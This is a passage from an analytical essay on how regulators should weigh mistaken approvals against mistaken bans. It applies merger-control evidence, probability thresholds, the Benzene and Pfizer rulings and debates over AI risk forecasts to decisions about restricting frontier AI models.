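Easterbrook preferred to err on the side of permission partly because he expected new competitors to erode a wrongly tolerated monopoly. In 2015 the American law professor Jonathan Baker argued that antitrust conservatives had overstated how readily this happens. The cartels that authorities have uncovered lasted about five years on average, and some lasted decades. The economists Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg found that prices jumped soon after the brewers Miller and Coors combined their American beer businesses in 2008. Anheuser-Busch, their largest competitor, raised its prices too instead of undercutting them.

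In September 2026 the European Commission published a much broader study, in which Joel Stiebale and Florian Szücs compared merging companies and their rivals with similar companies elsewhere. It covers almost 4,000 mergers that the Commission had approved since 1990, according to *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation* (Barbini and Renié, 2026). Over the five years after a merger, the number of patents, weighted by how often they were cited, fell by about 18%. Markups, the amount companies charge on top of their costs, rose by about 3–5%. Both changes affected rivals as well as the merging companies.

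Barbini and Renié, who work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, conclude that the Commission has been too lenient. The study concludes more cautiously that enforcement "has likely not been too strict". If high prices had quickly attracted new competitors, markups should have fallen back, so the results count against Easterbrook's premise. They don't refute it, since a five-year average can hide a recovery towards the end, and some companies may merge because innovation in their industry is already slowing.

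*A Sufficient Statistics Approach to Merger Evaluation* (Alfano, Carnehl and Stahl, 2026) estimates whether individual mergers left customers better or worse off. It compares the merged companies' revenue with what they would probably have earned separately. If customers spend more than they would have without the merger, the products have presumably become cheaper or better. If they spend less, the merger has probably hurt them. This inference depends on a particular model of how customers switch between products.

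Of 152 mergers the Commission approved, the average one made no difference to customers, but about 20% significantly harmed them, including six of the 15 the Commission had investigated in depth. Alfano and colleagues also calculate that even the mergers that passed the first review would have had to cut costs by roughly 6–11% to leave customers no worse off. Mistaken approvals therefore seem fairly common, although blocking every merger would not have helped customers on average.

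Slow correction weakens the case for permission but does not defeat it. In the earlier example, the total cost of a mistaken ban overtook that of a wrongly tolerated monopoly in the sixth year. If the monopoly instead cost customers €10 million a year for five years before it began to fade, its total cost would be €60 million, and the ban, at €4 million a year, would not exceed that until the sixteenth year. The case for permission then depends on how long mistaken bans last. The ban on minimum resale prices lasted 96 years, but the Commission blocked a merger of two Greek airlines in 2011 and approved it in 2013.

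Mistaken prohibitions are also harder to study, because nobody can observe a merger that never happened. The Commission has cleared 95% of the deals it reviewed in the past ten years without conditions, according to The Brussels Times, but companies may have dropped or redesigned others for fear of a refusal. Berkeley Policy Institute's *What do the numbers reveal on whether merger policy is 'too permissive'* reports that Jenny and four colleagues made this argument in a May 2026 editorial, and that they think these hidden effects may be the most important result of merger policy. They may be right, but some of the dropped deals would have harmed customers, and merger control is partly meant to discourage those.

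The choice of researchers is also disputed. The Commission asked Oxera, a consultancy, to study how mergers affect innovation and investment, and Oxera reviewed more than 450 publications. Max Bank (2026) objects in *Conflict of Interest* that Oxera also advises companies on their mergers. That is a good reason to check Oxera's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

*Somewhere Over the Rainbow* (2026), a critique of the draft EU guidelines, argues that mistaken approvals and mistaken prohibitions are both real problems and that authorities should treat them alike. Equal treatment is reasonable when the two mistakes do about the same amount of harm. The European Commission estimates that all its competition enforcement saves customers €12–21 billion a year, so a $1 trillion AI disaster would cancel out several decades of those savings.

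Nothing like market entry would correct an AI disaster. After a cyberattack, hospitals could limit further damage by restoring their networks and repairing their software, but they could not bring back patients who had died. A vaccine might end a pandemic. By definition, people could not correct a permanent loss of control over AI. They might get a warning in time from small accidents, but only if those happened first.

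Mistaken restrictions on AI may be easier to correct. The American government lifted its order against Anthropic's models within three weeks, and a six-month delay ends on its own. Easterbrook's fear would apply much more to a worldwide ban on advanced AI, because no country would have a model whose safe use could show that the ban was unnecessary.

### When waiting for evidence is worthwhile

Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, uses the costs of the two mistakes to work out when a regulator should restrict a technology at once, allow it at once, or wait and monitor it.

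Imagine a test that gives every AI model a danger score. Harmful models score higher on average, but the scores overlap, so any cutoff will stop some harmless models and miss some harmful ones. Lowering the cutoff catches more harmful models but also stops more harmless ones. The best cutoff depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, how common harmful models are, and how well the test separates them from harmless ones.

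Suppose a disaster does 50 times as much harm as a delay, as in the example release, and harmful models score one standard deviation higher on average. The table shows the results at the best cutoff.

| Probability of harm before the test | Harmless models the regulator stops | Harmful models the regulator stops | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | More than 99.9% | Almost all | Restrict at once |
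| 2% | 32% | 70% | Wait and monitor |
| 0.01% | Almost none | Fewer than one in a million | Allow at once |

If half of such models are harmful, the regulator should stop almost all of them whatever their scores, and if only one in 10,000 is harmful, it should allow almost all of them. Waiting for the result is pointless in either case. If 2% are harmful, the result could easily change the decision, so it is worth waiting for. Waiting is best when the costs of the two possible mistakes, each weighted by its probability, are similar. Here a 98% chance of wasting $20 billion is nearly equivalent to a 2% chance of losing $1 trillion.

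A better test makes waiting worthwhile in more cases. If harmful models scored two standard deviations higher than harmless ones, the regulator could safely let through about 17% of the harmless models even when half of all models were harmful. If the test couldn't tell the two apart, even a slight difference between the weighted losses from each mistake would lead the regulator to ban or permit the models outright. Kaivanto thinks this partly explains why people who distrust scientists' risk assessments end up at opposite extremes. The two groups have no evidence they both accept, so each acts on its own view of how bad each mistake would be.

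An irreversible mistake, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights, does extra harm by removing the chance to decide later with better evidence. Kaivanto would add the value of this lost chance to L.

Regulators can also keep L small while they learn. A *regulatory sandbox* lets a company try a new product on a small scale for a limited time, often about six months, while the regulator watches. Kaivanto argues that sandboxes suit particular uses of AI but not general-purpose models, because these have so many uses that nobody can list all the losses a mistake could cause.

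That is also a serious objection to using the threshold formula for frontier AI. A theory of harm makes the calculation easier by limiting it to one danger, such as attacks on hospitals, and Kaivanto requires a regulator to choose a specific restriction before estimating the costs. If extra monitoring cost $1 billion and prevented $200 billion of damage, a 0.5% probability of disaster would be enough to justify it. The amount of proof should therefore depend on the remedy, and a regulator could order cheap precautions with much less proof than it would need to justify a delay.

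### When every link holds up and the case fails

Judges who assess each link in a theory of harm separately can reach the wrong conclusion about the whole theory. If a theory has four independent links and each is 80% likely, every link passes the "more likely than not" test, but the whole theory is only 41% likely. Under the merger standard, the regulator should therefore lose, even though each link passes the test.

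The regulator's theory about the example release has six links. If each link were 80% likely, the whole theory would be about 26% likely, which is too low for the merger standard but far above a 2% threshold. Even if each link were only 52% likely, the theory would still reach about 2%. A low threshold therefore lets regulators act on long causal chains, but it could also let them delay a model on the basis of six guesses, each only slightly more likely than not. Lawmakers who choose a low threshold would be wise to require real evidence for each link as well.

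Describing a theory in more detail shouldn't by itself make it less likely. If a developer splits a link that is 80% likely into two equally likely steps, the first step should be about 89% likely, and so should the second if the first happens. An analyst who assigns 80% to each step lowers the link's probability to 64% without learning anything new.

Several routes can also lead to the same disaster. If three independent routes each had a 41% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one would do so is 79%. A regulator that had to prove a single route more likely than not would still lose on all three.

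### Proving a risk instead of a disaster

Under the adapted requirement, the regulator would only have to prove a substantial risk, which for the example release could mean at least a 2% chance of disaster.

The US Supreme Court adopted a similar approach in its 1980 *Benzene* decision. Benzene causes leukaemia, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA reasoned that, because nobody had identified a safe level, it should set the lowest limit that industry could achieve. The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the leading opinion, said OSHA first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk under the old limit.

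Stevens did not set an exact figure for a significant risk. He thought a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't count, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well count. OSHA didn't need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them.

OSHA brought back the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, this time with numerical estimates of the risk. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan later estimated that workers' exposure above that level between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 deaths from leukaemia. Demanding proof of a risk is much less strict than demanding proof of a disaster, but people can still die because of the delay while the regulator gathers it.

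The *Benzene* approach can also give the wrong answer when experts are very unsure how large a risk is. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a model carries a 10% risk of disaster and a 60% chance that it carries none. The overall risk is 4%, twice the 2% threshold for the example release. But a regulator that had to show that the risk was more likely than not above 2% would lose, because there is a 60% chance that it is zero. Allowing cautious assumptions, as Stevens did, would partly solve this problem.

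EU judges required less proof in *Pfizer* (2002). Farmers added the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed to make livestock grow faster, and the EU banned this use because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. Pfizer, which made the antibiotic, argued that the EU had no proof of this and had disregarded its own scientific committee. The court upheld the ban. It ruled that the EU could act before anyone had fully established that a risk was real or how serious it was, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk that rested on conjecture. Officials could also depart from their scientists' advice if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

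If EU judges applied *Pfizer* to frontier AI, a trial in which volunteers attacked a copy of a hospital network would probably be enough scientific support for that link. A theory of AI takeover would be easier to challenge, because a court might regard its later steps as conjecture. *Pfizer* requires evidence of a risk but doesn't specify how large the risk must be, so a regulator would still need something like the threshold formula to decide whether a well-supported risk justified the burden of a restriction.

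### Weighing the size of the harm

The Furman Review's "balance of harms" test would have brought similar reasoning into British merger control. Suppose the bicycle merger has a 30% chance of costing riders €100 million and a 70% chance of saving them €10 million. Under the usual standard, the CMA has to approve the merger because harm is unlikely. Under the Furman test, it would compare an expected loss of €30 million with an expected gain of €7 million and block the deal. The formula gives the same answer, because the 30% chance of harm is above the threshold of 10 ÷ 110, or about 9%.

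Britain did not adopt the test. Critics objected that the CMA would have had to put figures on harms it could barely predict, and that a tribunal would have struggled to review them. They also feared that the test would discourage investment in start-ups. In 2021 the government consulted on a simpler change that would have let the CMA block deals by the most powerful digital companies if there was a realistic prospect of harm. It dropped that proposal in 2022, again partly because of fears about investment. A 2024 law requires those companies only to report certain deals in advance.

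The case for weighing the size of the harm is stronger for AI than for mergers, because one of the two mistakes can do much more harm than the other. But the objection that the figures are unreliable is also stronger, because AI regulators lack the kind of experience the CMA has of how earlier mergers turned out.

### Limits in numbers

Some researchers want AI companies to work with explicit probabilities anyway, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, urged companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a highly advanced AI before they build it. He compared this with the first nuclear test in 1945, which went ahead after physicist Arthur Compton put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at slightly under one in three million.

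In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggest using such figures less directly. A company would decide how much risk was acceptable, work out which capabilities would push a model past that limit, and base its decisions mainly on tests of those capabilities. The estimates would help the company set its capability thresholds, but nobody would have to calculate a new probability of disaster for every release.

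Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, because those estimates rest on forecasters' personal judgement. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI. Astronomers can work out the danger from asteroids by combining physics with observations of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop.

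Those judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. Among the AI experts alone, a quarter gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. If a regulator's advisers disagreed this much about a model and the threshold were 2%, the regulator's choice of adviser would decide the case.

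A good track record wouldn't show which forecasters to trust about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who is identical except that they never give a figure below 1%. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000, but such events are so rare that the mistake would hardly affect their score. Under a common scoring method, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters, which would push estimates of AI risk up.

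Narayanan and Kapoor add that people often combine these risk estimates with almost unlimited losses, so that even a tiny probability seems to justify drastic action. They want governments to choose policies that help across a wide range of estimates, including estimates that the risk is negligible.

One reply is that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would increase it. Nor can a regulator avoid the problem by refusing to name a probability. Given the costs in the example release, allowing publication makes sense only if the chance of disaster is below about 2%, whether or not the regulator states that figure.

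A regulator often doesn't need a precise figure. If credible estimates for the example release ranged from 5% to 30%, they would all lead to the same decision. When estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the outcome can depend on how the regulator combines them. If nine advisers say 0.1% and one says 20%, the median is 0.1% but the average is about 2.1%. The formula uses the average if all ten advisers are equally credible, so a single high estimate could delay the model. The regulator should examine that adviser's reasons before giving the estimate equal weight.

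The objection also applies much more strongly to extinction than to the separate links in a theory of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can usefully forecast AI milestones, because the results come in soon enough to show who is good at it. A regulator could ask forecasters whether volunteers would do better with the new model, or whether a comparable public model would appear within six months, and then check their answers. Nobody can yet check forecasts about the later steps of an AI takeover like this. A regulator that restricted a model because of such forecasts would have to admit that it was relying largely on judgement, and lawmakers would have to decide beforehand whether to allow that.
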